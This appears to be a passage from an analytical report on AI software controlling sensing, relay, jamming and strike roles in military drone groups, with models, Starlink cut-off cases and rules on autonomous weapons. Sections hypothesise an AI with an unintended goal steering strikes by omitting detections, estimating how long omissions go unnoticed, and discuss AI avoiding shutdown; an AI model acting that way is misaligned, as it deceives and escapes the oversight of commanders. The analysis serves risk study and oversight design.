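Suppose the relay in the example group can support only one of the three strike aircraft at a time. For B aircraft of which M can fight at once, the model gives a strength proportional to 2BM − M², which is 5 here. A fourth strike aircraft would raise it to 7, but relay capacity for a second strike aircraft would raise it to 8. Atkinson and colleagues find more generally that, against an opponent who aims, enabling one more existing unit to fight is worth more than adding a unit to the reserve while less than half the force can fight. Once more than half can fight, adding a unit to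 the reserve is worth more.

*Optimising structure in a networked Lanchester Model for Fires and Manoeuvre* (Kalloniatis, Hoek and colleagues, 2021) adds explicit links along which a force can move its reserves. In one scenario, two Blue units face two Red units, and two more Red units can reinforce the front two. Each Red unit starts 20% weaker than a Blue one. Blue wins when Red's firepower is 91% of Blue's, because Red's front units collapse before enough help arrives, but Red wins at 92%.

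Red already had 60% more strength in total, and the network let it use strength that would otherwise have stood idle, as long as it did so quickly enough. The links in this model carry troops and supplies, so it is only indirect evidence about links that carry messages. But it illustrates how a slightly slower link, or one slowed on purpose, could reverse the result of an evenly balanced fight.

### How much the mission depends on each aircraft

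Combat equations lump similar units together, so they can't divide the credit for one strike between a relay and a strike aircraft. The Shapley value, which some developers use to share rewards in training, can. If v(S) is what a subgroup S achieves by itself, the share of player i among n players is

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every subgroup S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the players in S arrive before i when all players arrive in random order. The second is what i adds by joining S.

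Suppose a strike on a launcher succeeds and scores 1 if it includes the relay, at least one of the two sensor aircraft and at least one of the three strike aircraft. This example leaves out the jammers. The six aircraft can join the group in 720 different orders, and in each order one aircraft makes success possible when it joins. That aircraft is the relay in 420 orders, each sensor aircraft in 96 and each strike aircraft in 36. Dividing these counts by 720 gives shares of 0.583 for the relay, 0.133 for each sensor aircraft and 0.05 for each strike aircraft.

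A second relay would cut each relay's share to 0.193, so the two together would hold less than the single relay did. Each sensor aircraft's share would rise to the same value, because the group would then have two of each. The mission would need relaying as much as before, but either relay could do it.

The calculation can also include the human approver. With one relay and an approver whose consent is essential, each has a share of 0.39. Their Shapley values are equal because the strike fails if either is missing. The Shapley value does not account for the fact that everything the approver knows comes through the relay.

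### Two blocs and what can replace them

The relay and the sensor aircraft have a combined share of 0.85, and the three strike aircraft have a combined share of 0.15. These totals understate the importance of controlling strikes when one program controls all three strike aircraft. Each strike aircraft has a small share only because the other two can replace it, and they cannot do so if the program refuses to strike.

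When an AI controls whole roles, it makes more sense to treat information as one player and strike as another. The mission needs both, so each has a share of 1/2. The result changes when people have their own equipment outside the group, which the table counts as a third player.

| What people have outside the group | Information bloc | Strike bloc | People's own equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
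| Other weapons, but no other sensors or links | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Other sensors and links, but no other weapons | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Both | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

Whether the information bloc or the strike bloc has more leverage depends on which one people can't replace. An army with artillery, missiles and crewed aircraft has many ways to hit a launcher once it knows where the launcher is, but it may have only one way to see that far behind the front, so the information bloc has more leverage. In an army with satellite pictures and spotters but very little ammunition, the strike bloc has more.

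The table also shows that if people have both kinds of equipment, the two blocs hold a combined 1/3 when different parties control them. A single program that controls both holds 1/2, because it no longer needs anyone's cooperation. Buying one stack for all four roles therefore gives that stack more leverage than the two blocs had under separate control, even if the aircraft stay the same.

Analysts of combat networks often use a simpler test. *Complex Electromagnetic Space Combat System-of-systems Modeling and Key Node Identification Method* (2025) describes deleting one node at a time and measuring what percentage of the force's capability is lost. Its case study is a clash at sea between a carrier formation and a small attacking force, each with an early-warning aircraft and an electronic warfare aircraft.

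Like counterfactual credit in training, this test gives a score of zero to any aircraft that has a spare. An analyst who used only this test might leave both sensor aircraft unprotected, because each is the other's spare.

Another gap in the deletion formula is that it sets a node's score at zero if the force becomes stronger without that node. This may be reasonable for finding which losses weaken the force most. For judging software, it hides the most important case, because a sensing program that misleads the approver would get the same score as one that does nothing.

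Few models treat information in more detail. Kaplan, Kress and Szechtman (2009) noted in *Confronting Entrenched Insurgents* that very few combat models dealt with intelligence, and that none of those covered guerrilla war. In their own model, the quality of intelligence changes as the number of insurgents falls. But the model treats intelligence as either accurate or missing, and doesn't include the possibility that a supplier has shaped it.

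### Steering with a picture and steering with a weapon

Shapley shares and deletion tests compare results with and without a party, so they measure blocking well. They do not detect steering, because a party that steers still takes part and the mission succeeds.

If there are two launchers and time to strike only one, a program that controls the information can steer the choice of target by leaving one launcher off the display. A program that controls only the strike aircraft, and can't release a weapon without consent, can carry out the approved strike or fail to, but it has very little influence over which launcher is chosen.

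If the strike program can release weapons without consent, it doesn't have to persuade anyone and can attack anything within range whose position it knows, including targets no approver would accept. An AI that controls only the information can rarely get such targets attacked, because its false reports would have to pass people's checks.

The case for strikes therefore depends heavily on whether the aircraft can physically release a weapon without a person's consent. Engineers can build a lock that prevents this, but no similar lock can keep a picture complete, because a person or a system always has to choose what goes into it.

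Washburn's conditions also imply that controlling the weapons alone is less useful to an AI the more an attack depends on fresh information. Without the information bloc, a strike program can still hit fixed targets such as bridges and buildings. But it loses most of its ability to hit a launcher that has moved, unless the strike aircraft can search for themselves.

### Detection and irreversibility

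People usually notice an unauthorised strike at once, because a weapon is missing, something has exploded, and the approver knows that nobody asked for approval. If the stack leaves a detection off the display, people may see no sign of the omission.

Suppose an outside source looks at the right place in 5% of such cases. On average, the program could leave out 20 detections before someone discovered an omission, and there would be a 36% chance that the first 20 all went unnoticed. Even when discovered, a single omission looks much like an ordinary error. If outside sources checked half the cases, the average would fall to 2. The hidden advantage of the information roles therefore shrinks quickly as people add sources the stack doesn't control.

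The best argument that control of strikes is more dangerous is that a strike can't be undone. A commander who learns that a report is false can still cancel the strike if it hasn't happened yet, but shutting down a misaligned strike program after its first unauthorised attack doesn't undo that attack. It is quite plausible that one such attack would do more harm than 20 biased selections if it hits a crowd and each biased selection only replaces one legitimate target with another.

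But errors in information can be irreversible too. A false report becomes irreversible once somebody acts on it, which can happen within minutes in the example group. Jamming can also cause harm without a strike, such as by drowning out a distress call. So the irreversibility of strikes is a reason for a strong check immediately before a weapon is released, but it doesn't show that earlier errors are harmless.

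### One stack in many groups

The example group can make at most a few strikes before it has to rearm, but its pictures can also go to other drone groups, artillery and headquarters planning next week's operations. Three BACN relay aircraft supported thousands of strikes by others in a single year. If an information bloc supplies information to ten strike units, any one of which could carry out the strike, the bloc's Shapley share is 10/11 and each strike unit's is less than 1%.

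Through their reach, aircraft in information roles also help determine where a force concentrates. Slavík and Švígler prove that when every unit has aimed fire and commanders want to destroy as many opponents as possible, the best plan commits either nothing or just enough to win at each battlefield, with at most one exception.

Suppose 60 units face 50 equally good opponents in the east and another 50 in the west. An even split destroys 20 opponents, but sending 50 units to one side and 10 to the other destroys 51. The total is the same whichever side gets the 50 units, so whoever breaks the tie decides which side is won. If the plan relies on the stack's own counts, one extra opponent in a report would be enough to break the tie. A commander who reviewed the plan would find nothing wrong with it, since it is the best plan for the numbers reported.

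When many groups run the same software, they are also less useful as checks on each other. A second group with different software reduces the first group's leverage because it can serve as a substitute sensor. If both run the same software with the same unintended goal, the second may leave out the same detections as the first. People would then believe they had other sensors and that the information bloc held 1/6, when it actually held 1/2 or more.

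Omissions are harder to conceal when many groups make them, though. If 100 groups each leave out one detection a day, and outside sources discover 5% of those omissions, the chance that a day passes without a discovery is about 0.6%. People can also find patterns that would not be visible in any single group, but only if they collect the discrepancies in one place instead of treating each as a local fault.

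For control of strikes, scale matters most in the first hour. If 100 groups had strike programs that could release weapons without consent, 300 aircraft could act before anyone understood the first report, so quick detection would do little to limit the damage. A program that reported selectively would need much longer to do comparable damage, and its risk of discovery would grow during that time.

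### The power-seeking argument

The comparison so far has assumed an AI with an unintended goal and asked what it could do. Some researchers argue that many different final goals would lead an AI to gain or keep control. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) made this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They define power in a situation as the average value an optimal agent could obtain from there, across a range of possible goals. They prove that in problems with certain symmetries, most goals make it optimal to keep more options open, which often means avoiding shutdown.

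Suppose a program can accept shutdown, which leads to one final outcome, or keep running and later choose among three others. If its goal assigns each of the four outcomes a random value between 0 and 1, the best outcome is one of those three in 75% of cases. The expected value of the best of the three is 0.75, against 0.5 for shutdown. The program usually keeps running because that leaves more outcomes available, even though nothing in the example gives it a goal of surviving.

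This reasoning lends some support to the view that control of information matters more. A sensor or relay aircraft can be reused, and each use leaves later choices open. A strike drone with a built-in warhead can be used only once, so attacking one target rules out every other target it could have hit. An AI that wanted to keep its options open would have a reason to hold on to the sensors and the relay and to use the weapons sparingly. But an armed drone that hasn't attacked yet is also an option, so the argument supports keeping control of both more clearly than it supports favouring either one.

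Critics accept much of the mathematics but dispute how widely it applies. The theorems concern optimal behaviour in problems with a finite number of fully observable states, while a drone group has imperfect software and observes very little of the battlefield. Training also doesn't pick goals at random. It might well produce control software with the goal of returning to base promptly, and shutdown would not set back that goal.

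The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined the broader claim in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He found that an agent with randomly chosen desires would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and give it more choices later. He found no such leaning towards gathering resources or improving itself, and concluded that the argument only weakly supports predictions of catastrophe.

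Gallow's narrower list is still relevant to the information roles, since sensing reduces what an agent leaves to chance and a relay keeps later choices available. This is a reason to test for such behaviour, but only weak evidence that any existing stack shows it.

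## What happened when armies lost networks or intelligence

Several times in recent wars, someone has cut an army off from a satellite network or a source of intelligence mid-campaign. These cases are a rough test of blocking power outside a model. In each one, people or companies made the decision, and no AI controlled the network. Observers can compare the fighting before and after each cutoff, but troops, weather and tactics changed at the same time, and many early reports came from one side.

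Most of the evidence concerns Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Its satellites do the same job as relay aircraft, letting a unit with a small dish, called a terminal, send drone video and receive orders over any distance.

### The February 2026 cut-off

Russian forces relied on Starlink although SpaceX never officially sold it in Russia. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes reports from 2024 that terminals were arriving through third countries in the names of front men. By the end of 2025, Russian units were also mounting them on attack drones. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026), the terminals let a cheap drone with an average range of 30 km hit vehicles on a highway up to 100 km behind the front. On 27 January 2026, a drone reportedly guided through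 Starlink struck a passenger train, and Ukraine pressed SpaceX to act.

Sources date the Starlink cut-off from 1 to 5 February, mainly because it happened in two steps. The Insider's *No connection* reports that by 31 January terminals moving faster than 90 km/h were losing their signal, which would stop a fast drone but not a dish in a trench. TechSpot reported that Musk announced on 1 February that the measures against Russia had worked, and BBC News' *Musk cuts Starlink access for Russian forces* (2026) gives that date for the entire change.

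The other step was a whitelist, which disconnected every terminal in Ukraine that the Ukrainian government had not approved. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced it on 2 February. Naber (2026), in *What happened after Elon Musk took the Russian army offline*, says that SpaceX began requiring verification on 4 February. OSW, a Warsaw research centre, dates the disconnection to 5 February in *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war*. *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) reports that Russian troops complained of mass disruption that day. So Russian drones probably lost Starlink around 1 February, and soldiers on the ground three or four days later.

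### Fewer assaults and a Ukrainian advance

The fall in combat engagements in early February is weak evidence that losing Starlink reduced Russian assaults. Ukraine's General Staff counted 338 engagements on 1 February and no more than 200 on any day from 2 to 8 February, a fall of at least 40%. But The Insider, which reports these figures, puts the average for January and February at about 180 a day, so 1 February was unusually violent and the following week was normal. The count also fell on 2 February, before the whitelist disconnected anyone on the ground.

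Soldiers' accounts are better evidence, because some came from the Russian side. Pro-war Russian bloggers complained that command posts had no drone video and that commanders could no longer guide assault troops step by step. Naber heard intercepted recordings in which Russian soldiers said their pictures were no longer transmitting, though a Ukrainian unit had selected and supplied the recordings. One Ukrainian drone operator told the BBC that the Russians had lost half their capacity to attack. Other Ukrainian soldiers noticed little difference, or thought the weather and troop rotations had played a part.

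Ukraine then gained ground. The news agency AFP calculated from the Institute for the Study of War's data that Ukrainian forces regained 201 square kilometres from 11 to 15 February. The Insider also gives a more cautious estimate of 49 square kilometres, and a spokesman for Ukraine's Southern Command disputed reports of a major counter-offensive. The accounts differ partly because much of the fighting took place in a "grey zone" that neither side held, and analysts disagree on whether clearing Russian troops out of it counts as recapturing it. A better-supported finding, reported in The Moscow Times' *1 Month In, How Has Starlink Shutdown Impacted Russia's War Effort?* (2026), is that Ukraine took more territory than it lost in the last two weeks of February, for the first time since 2023.

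At least two things other than the cut-off could explain these events. Ukraine had sent extra troops to the area, reportedly two brigades (Wilk and Żochowski, 2026, *Ukrainian counterattacks in Zaporizhzhia Oblast. Day 1455 of the war*). Around 10 February, the Russian authorities also began to slow Telegram, a messaging service that many Russian units used to coordinate. The slowdown came too late to explain the confusion of 4 and 5 February, but it overlapped with the Ukrainian advance.

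Russian forces lost Starlink along the whole front, but Ukraine advanced mainly in Zaporizhzhia and Dnipropetrovsk, where it had fresh troops. In the same two weeks, Russian forces took more towns north of Pokrovsk and moved closer to Sloviansk. If losing the network were enough to make an army retreat, Russia should have lost ground in more places. This comparison doesn't show how the two Ukrainian brigades would have done against an opponent that still had Starlink, and they may well have needed both the outage and fresh troops.

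Russia's tactics may also have limited the damage. The Kyiv Independent's *'Don't believe in fairy tales'* argues that small, dispersed Russian assaults hardly need Starlink, while Ukrainian operations depend heavily on coordination over the internet.

### How long the effect lasted

Russia replaced some of what Starlink had provided within days, and other parts took months.

| What Starlink had provided | What Russia used instead | Main drawback |
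|---|---|---|
| Internet at command posts | Dishes for its Yamal and Express satellites, arriving in bulk by 9 February | Large dishes that are slow to set up and easy to spot |
| Messages between units at the front | Radios, field telephones and cable | Ukraine could listen to the radios |
| Live control of drones far behind the front | Mesh networks of drones | Many drones have to fly at once |

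The substitutes worked, but badly. The Insider quotes a review in which Russian troops said the dish shifted in the wind, lost its signal and revealed their position to the enemy. Yamal satellites are also much higher than Starlink's, so signals take longer to arrive. Cutting off Starlink also let Ukraine intercept some Russian communications. A Ukrainian officer near Lyman told The Kyiv Independent that Russian drone pilots now passed on information by radio, which he could intercept.

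Estimates of how long the advantage would last depended on what people expected Russia to replace. Ivan Stupak, a former Ukrainian intelligence officer, estimated in February that it would last about two months, and in March that it would last about three. The Institute for the Study of War thought Russia would need at least half a year to recreate some of the effects of its long-range strikes in January. Naber reports that Russian shelling had increased again by mid-February, though mostly against positions that Russia had already mapped.

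The longer estimate has proved fairly accurate. Russia's nearest equivalent to Starlink, Rassvet, consisted in February of 16 satellites awaiting launch. In October, Kirichenko (2026) reported in *As Starlink Falters for Ukraine, Russia's Rival Rassvet Network Is Already Flying* that the network was small and partly broken but already steering drones over the front. Ukrainian military intelligence says that Russia uses it for military communications (Flynn, 2026, *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine*). Russia therefore had a partial satellite replacement after about eight months. Mesh networks and glide bombs had already filled some of the gap, so it is hard to say when the cut-off stopped having an effect.

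### Kherson in 2022

According to a 2025 Reuters investigation, Musk ordered engineers to cut Starlink coverage during a Ukrainian advance in the Kherson region in the autumn of 2022. The Insider, in its account of the investigation, says he feared a Russian nuclear response if Ukraine was too successful. Reuters reported that Ukrainian units lost communications and that an attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav failed. SpaceX called the reporting inaccurate but didn't say what was wrong with it.

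If the account is right, the shutdown blocked one manoeuvre and perhaps let some Russian troops escape. Ukraine still took Beryslav and the city of Kherson that November.

Accounts also differ about Ukrainian naval drones near Crimea. The Insider says that Starlink stopped working during their mission, while RFE/RL's *Russia's Starlink Setback* says that SpaceX refused access there. Unlike a refusal, a shutdown during an attack leaves an army no time to choose another plan.

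### The intelligence pause of March 2025

The United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine in early March 2025, after President Trump and President Zelensky quarrelled in public. The CIA's director confirmed the pause on 5 March, and Washington ended it on 11 March after talks in Saudi Arabia. The pause is a test of what happens when an army loses sensing, because Ukraine kept its weapons and most of its communications. Washington had also paused military aid deliveries, but a few days without them would have had little effect on the weapons Ukraine already had.

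The satellite company Maxar suspended Ukraine's access to images supplied through a US government programme. Ukraine also reportedly lost some of its warning of missile launches and American help with finding targets inside Russia. France said it was continuing to share intelligence, and Ukraine could still scout the front with its own drones and attack targets at known locations. Russia said it shot down 337 Ukrainian drones, 91 of them over the Moscow region, on the night before the pause ended.

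At about the same time, Russian forces recaptured Sudzha, the main town Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region. They had been threatening its supply road for weeks, so the pause may have hastened a retreat that was likely anyway. The week-long pause was also too short to reveal much about sensing, because information about targets found beforehand would have remained useful for several days.

### The speed limits of autumn 2026

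In October 2026 Ukraine faced a much more selective restriction. Its drones use Starshield, the military version of Starlink, and on 14 October they began to lose their connection above 160 km/h. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that the limit fell to between 60 and 80 km/h the next day and then rose again. Cirrone's *Ukraine regains critical Starlink service after restrictions disrupt drone operations* (2026) reports Ukraine's statement on 24 October that its access was back. The limits returned in November.

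Interceptor drones that lose contact above 161 km/h can't catch Russian Shahed attack drones, Zelensky said in the Associated Press's *Zelenskyy Says Starshield Restrictions Threaten Ukraine's Energy Defenses Ahead of Winter* (2026). UNN's *Starshield restrictions in Ukraine continue* quotes a Ukrainian diplomat who said that Ukraine could intercept Russia's jet-powered drones only after they reached Ukrainian-held territory. The limit also affects attacks because some of Ukraine's most-used drones could fly at only half their earlier speed, Cook (2026) reports in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*. At 160 km/h, a drone takes about 38 minutes to cross 100 km of defended territory, compared with 19 minutes at twice that speed, so air defences have more time to shoot it down. That may partly explain why some missions suffered very heavy losses and commanders cancelled others, as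 military sources describe in The Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*.

Nobody has publicly accepted responsibility. Two US officials and a Western official said the October order came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*. A senior US official replied that the president had made no such request, which leaves open whether someone else did. Musk said the US government decides on any limits. Zelensky said SpaceX later denied any restrictions and blamed a technical problem. Ukraine could measure the effect every day but could not establish who had caused it or whether it was deliberate.

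Ukrainian military sources say the November limits apply only over occupied parts of Ukraine, although Zelensky also mentioned the front line. If the sources are right, this case is closer to steering than the others. Whoever set the limits made attacks harder in one area and left operations elsewhere alone, which could change Ukraine's choice of targets without any false reports.

### Attacks that need less of a network

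Both armies have responded to jamming and disconnection by making their drones less dependent on a radio link. A fibre-optic drone receives commands through a thin cable that it unrolls behind it, so it has no radio link to jam. Such drones can reach targets 50 km away and sometimes farther, according to The Kyiv Independent. After the February cut-off, a source in CEPA's *Musk Throttles Russia's Battlefield Communications* said that the Russians had become very active with them. But the cable ties the aircraft to one pilot and limits its range, so fibre is a poor replacement for Starlink in strikes 100 km behind the front.

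Onboard terminal guidance is used at the end of the flight, when a drone is low, far from its pilot and often close to the enemy's jammers. The pilot selects a target on the video, and software on the drone tracks it and steers towards it even if the link fails. This could help a great deal, because most small attack drones miss. In a 2025 report for RUSI, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds estimated that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets. Jamming was one of several causes, and the share lost to jamming alone is less certain.

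In a 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar put the success rate at 10% to 20% for manually flown drones and 70% to 80% for drones with autonomous navigation. At the middle of those ranges, an army would need about seven manual drones for each hit but fewer than two autonomous ones. These figures are more than a year old, and both sides have since changed their jammers and drones, so the improvement may be quite different now.

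Disconnection did the most harm to attacks on moving targets. An attack on a stationary target needs no link if people plan it completely in advance. Ukraine hit industrial sites in the Russian region of Tatarstan in mid-November, while the Starshield limits were in force, and Russia kept attacking power stations after it lost Starlink. But one pro-Kremlin blogger conceded that precise strikes on moving targets such as rocket launchers had become harder.

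Software can also coordinate several drones when their communications are poor. Fink and Westlake (2026), who help develop such software, claim in *NATO Drones* that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions in Ukraine since April 2024, many of them under jamming. The total doesn't show how many missions succeeded or how they would have gone without the software.

Fink and Westlake also point out a drawback of this independence. Once drones enter an area where communications fail, people have little chance to correct bad intelligence, and autonomy can speed up its consequences. Adaptation therefore shifts influence from whoever controls the live network to whoever supplies the map and target list before launch.

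### Network power and the force to exploit it

Two theories from international relations help interpret these cases. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that global networks often grow around a few hubs that most traffic has to pass through. A state with legal authority over a hub can observe the traffic (the "panopticon effect") or deny others access (the "chokepoint effect"). Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. The United States used SWIFT data to track terrorist financing, and later the US and Europe had Iranian banks cut off from the system.

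Starlink fits this account closely. Ukraine and SpaceX could disconnect Russian terminals selectively because they could see which terminals Ukraine had approved, where each one was and how fast it was moving. Stupak noted that even a terminal registered by a paid accomplice would show up on the Russian side of the front. The 2025 pause and the Starshield limits also fit, since Ukraine depended on a supplier it couldn't quickly replace. But Farrell and Newman mostly explain who can cut off whom, and say less about how much a cut-off achieves on a battlefield.

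In *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), Erik Gartzke argues that disrupting an opponent's computers and communications does temporary damage, because the victim repairs them or finds another way to operate. The disruption has a lasting effect only if the attacker uses force before the victim recovers. He was writing about cyberattacks, but his argument applies to any outage the victim can work around.

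The February case supports both theories. SpaceX and Ukraine had the power to deny access, and Ukraine gained land mainly where it had troops ready to exploit the disruption. Yan Matveyev, a Russian military analyst living abroad, made Gartzke's point when he told RFE/RL at the time that a breakthrough requires large forces. Kherson in 2022 also fits Gartzke's theory. The reported outage delayed Ukrainian troops, but Russia was in no position to counter-attack and soon withdrew across the river.

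The Starshield limits are harder to reconcile with Gartzke's argument, which assumes that the victim can restore the service. Ukraine can't end the limits by repairing anything. They have lasted for weeks at a time, and the supplier can renew them for as long as it likes. Ukraine needs a substitute to reduce the supplier's leverage, just as the strike bloc in the earlier comparison lost leverage when people had other weapons. Russia's experience suggests that building even a partial substitute can take most of a year.

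None of these cases tests whether false information can steer an army. The closest is a trick that followed the whitelist. Ukrainian activists posed as a service that could reconnect Russian terminals, and soldiers sent them the details of 2,425. The BBC reports that Ukrainian artillery and drones then attacked many of those near the front. The false information did change what soldiers did, but it came from strangers on a messaging service, and Russia's security service was soon warning troops about it.

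In all the cases of disconnection, the army could see that something had stopped working and began to look for alternatives, often within days. If an AI ran the network, soldiers might not notice a problem, because they would already rely on what it sent them. If the pictures kept arriving but left out a launcher, soldiers would have no reason to set up another satellite dish.

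## Rules and safeguards for the information roles

Most rules on autonomous weapons apply when a weapon selects and attacks a target. They barely cover software that leaves a launcher off a display, moves a relay or picks a radar to jam, even when those choices determine which attack takes place.

### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It governs how the Pentagon designs, buys, tests and uses weapon systems with autonomous functions, including armed aircraft that people fly remotely. It does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it does not cover the example group's sensor aircraft and relay when they are considered separately.

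The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may still find, track and identify possible targets, alert the operator to them and time the shot. The example group's strike aircraft are semi-autonomous because they hold fire until the human approver consents.

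Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before forces receive them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment. The 2012 version of the directive gave some forms of electronic attack as an example of such force. A jammer that chooses which emitters to jam is probably exempt too, but the rules on testing, legal review and human judgement still apply to it.

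The exemption depends on the kind of force and the kind of target, not on whether the jamming enables a strike that kills people a minute later.

If the communications link fails or degrades, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft must not select and engage a target that an authorised operator has not already selected. A strike aircraft in the example group could finish an approved attack during an outage but could not choose a new target. However, an operator may select a group of targets beforehand. If the approver selected "the launchers in the eastern valley" and the link then failed, the software would decide which vehicles belonged to that group. The rule also does not prohibit software from causing the outage by moving the relay.

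According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 rewrite added a flowchart for the approval process and a working group to oversee it, but no major new limits on development. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 version as the latest. That June, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews. The deadline fell in early September, but no replacement appears to have been made public by late November. While the update was pending, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

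In the revised targeting doctrine it approved in April 2026, the Pentagon envisages systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Both statements could be true if the AI starts only actions such as sending out a sensor aircraft or jamming a radar, which the directive regulates lightly or not at all.

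### The UN talks

International talks on autonomous weapons are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026, the convention's group of government experts adopted a text after three years of work. The text describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, examines whether this description covers separate sensors.

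An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required a "functionally integrated combination". *EJIL: Talk!* explains that this wording suggested a component belonged to the system only if the weapon could not operate without it. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not be part of the system, because the battery can fire without it. Under the adopted wording, any sensor capable of contributing to an attack might count, even if its role changes between missions. The group's chair said the meaning was the same, but *EJIL: Talk!* casts doubt on this. If such a sensor counts, states may have to give it the legal review required for new weapons and means of warfare under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on armed conflict.

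For the example group, the definition's wording on human intervention probably matters more. If the approver consents to each strike, a person has intervened, so the group falls outside the definition no matter how many sensors count as components. The definition does not specify how much the approver must know for consent to qualify as intervention.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had called the July draft's definition workable and asked states not to weaken it. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the final text's affirmation that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. But it reported that states including Russia and the United States had weakened the text, which no longer refers to design and development, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Without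 traceability, an investigator may be unable to connect a strike with the detection that led to it.

The text keeps a requirement that people can understand the use and expected effects of these weapons, as the chair told a preparatory meeting, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. States disagree about how much such language requires. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control.

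The experts' text is non-binding, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Supporters of a treaty hoped that the convention's Review Conference in November would open negotiations on binding rules. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties, but decisions require consensus.

The conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that countries agreed to "elaborate" an instrument and that experts will report back in 2028, but that the decision does not mention binding rules. Russia had blocked formal negotiations all week, and the United States had proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement but acknowledged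 that others would see a glass half empty, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (Associated Press, via WFTV). Even a binding instrument might do little about the information roles if it kept the September definition, because software could control all of them while a person approved the strikes.

### When jamming counts as an attack

The law of armed conflict already applies to jamming, and its rules are stricter when the jamming counts as an "attack". Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Lawyers usually judge whether an act is violent by its foreseeable effects. Jamming that only silences a radio has not traditionally counted as an attack. Sending false navigation signals that will probably make an aircraft crash would count, because the expected result is death or destruction.

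Cases are harder to judge when equipment stops working without physical damage. The Tallinn Manual, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, records disagreement among its experts about when loss of function counts as damage. Most thought it did if the repair required new physical parts. By that test, jamming a radio would not be an attack if the radio works again as soon as the jamming stops.

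If the jamming is an attack, the people who plan it must direct it at a military objective and do everything feasible to verify the target. They must not go ahead if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I also requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, including jamming that is not an attack. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts many of the same rules as customary law and reviews its weapons under its own policies.

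The category can change during a flight. Suppose one of the example group's jammers disrupts satellite navigation in a valley that holds only a parked launcher. Then a rescue helicopter enters the valley in thick cloud. The same transmission could now foreseeably cause a crash. Software that classified the jamming only before take-off would miss the change, and the group's electronic support cannot detect the helicopter's navigation receiver.

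Radio law adds only weak protection in wartime. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for radio, requires countries to avoid harmful interference with each other's services. But it leaves them "entire freedom" over military radio installations, which must follow the rules on distress calls and interference only so far as possible. The union's Radio Regulations forbid false or misleading signals and protect distress frequencies, but the union cannot force a country at war to stop transmitting.

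National controls on frequencies have more effect in peacetime, and software is beginning to help administer them. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a Pentagon memorandum of September 2026 that supports Project Spectrum Strike, an AI-enabled program to automate the coordination and approval of federal radio spectrum use. The memorandum is about defence against drones, not jamming by them. If armed forces extended the idea to mixed groups, one program could submit a request to transmit and another could approve it before any person saw it.

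The table shows how the rules apply to each role in the example group.

| Role | Directive 3000.09 | UN experts' text, non-binding | Law of armed conflict | Radio rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Excludes unarmed aircraft | May count as a component of an autonomous weapon | Attackers must verify targets, whatever sensor they use | Apply to radar and data links, not to listening |
| Jamming | Probably covers it, without senior review | Does not name it; may count as a component | Attack rules if it foreseeably kills, injures or damages; otherwise constant care | Limit interference so far as possible |
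| Relay | Excludes unarmed aircraft | May count as a component | Constant care; no special rule for relays | Ordinary frequency rules |
| Strike | Covers it; senior review only if autonomous and not exempt | Covers it if no person intervenes | Full rules on attack | Apply only to its data links |

### The gap, and the case against closing it

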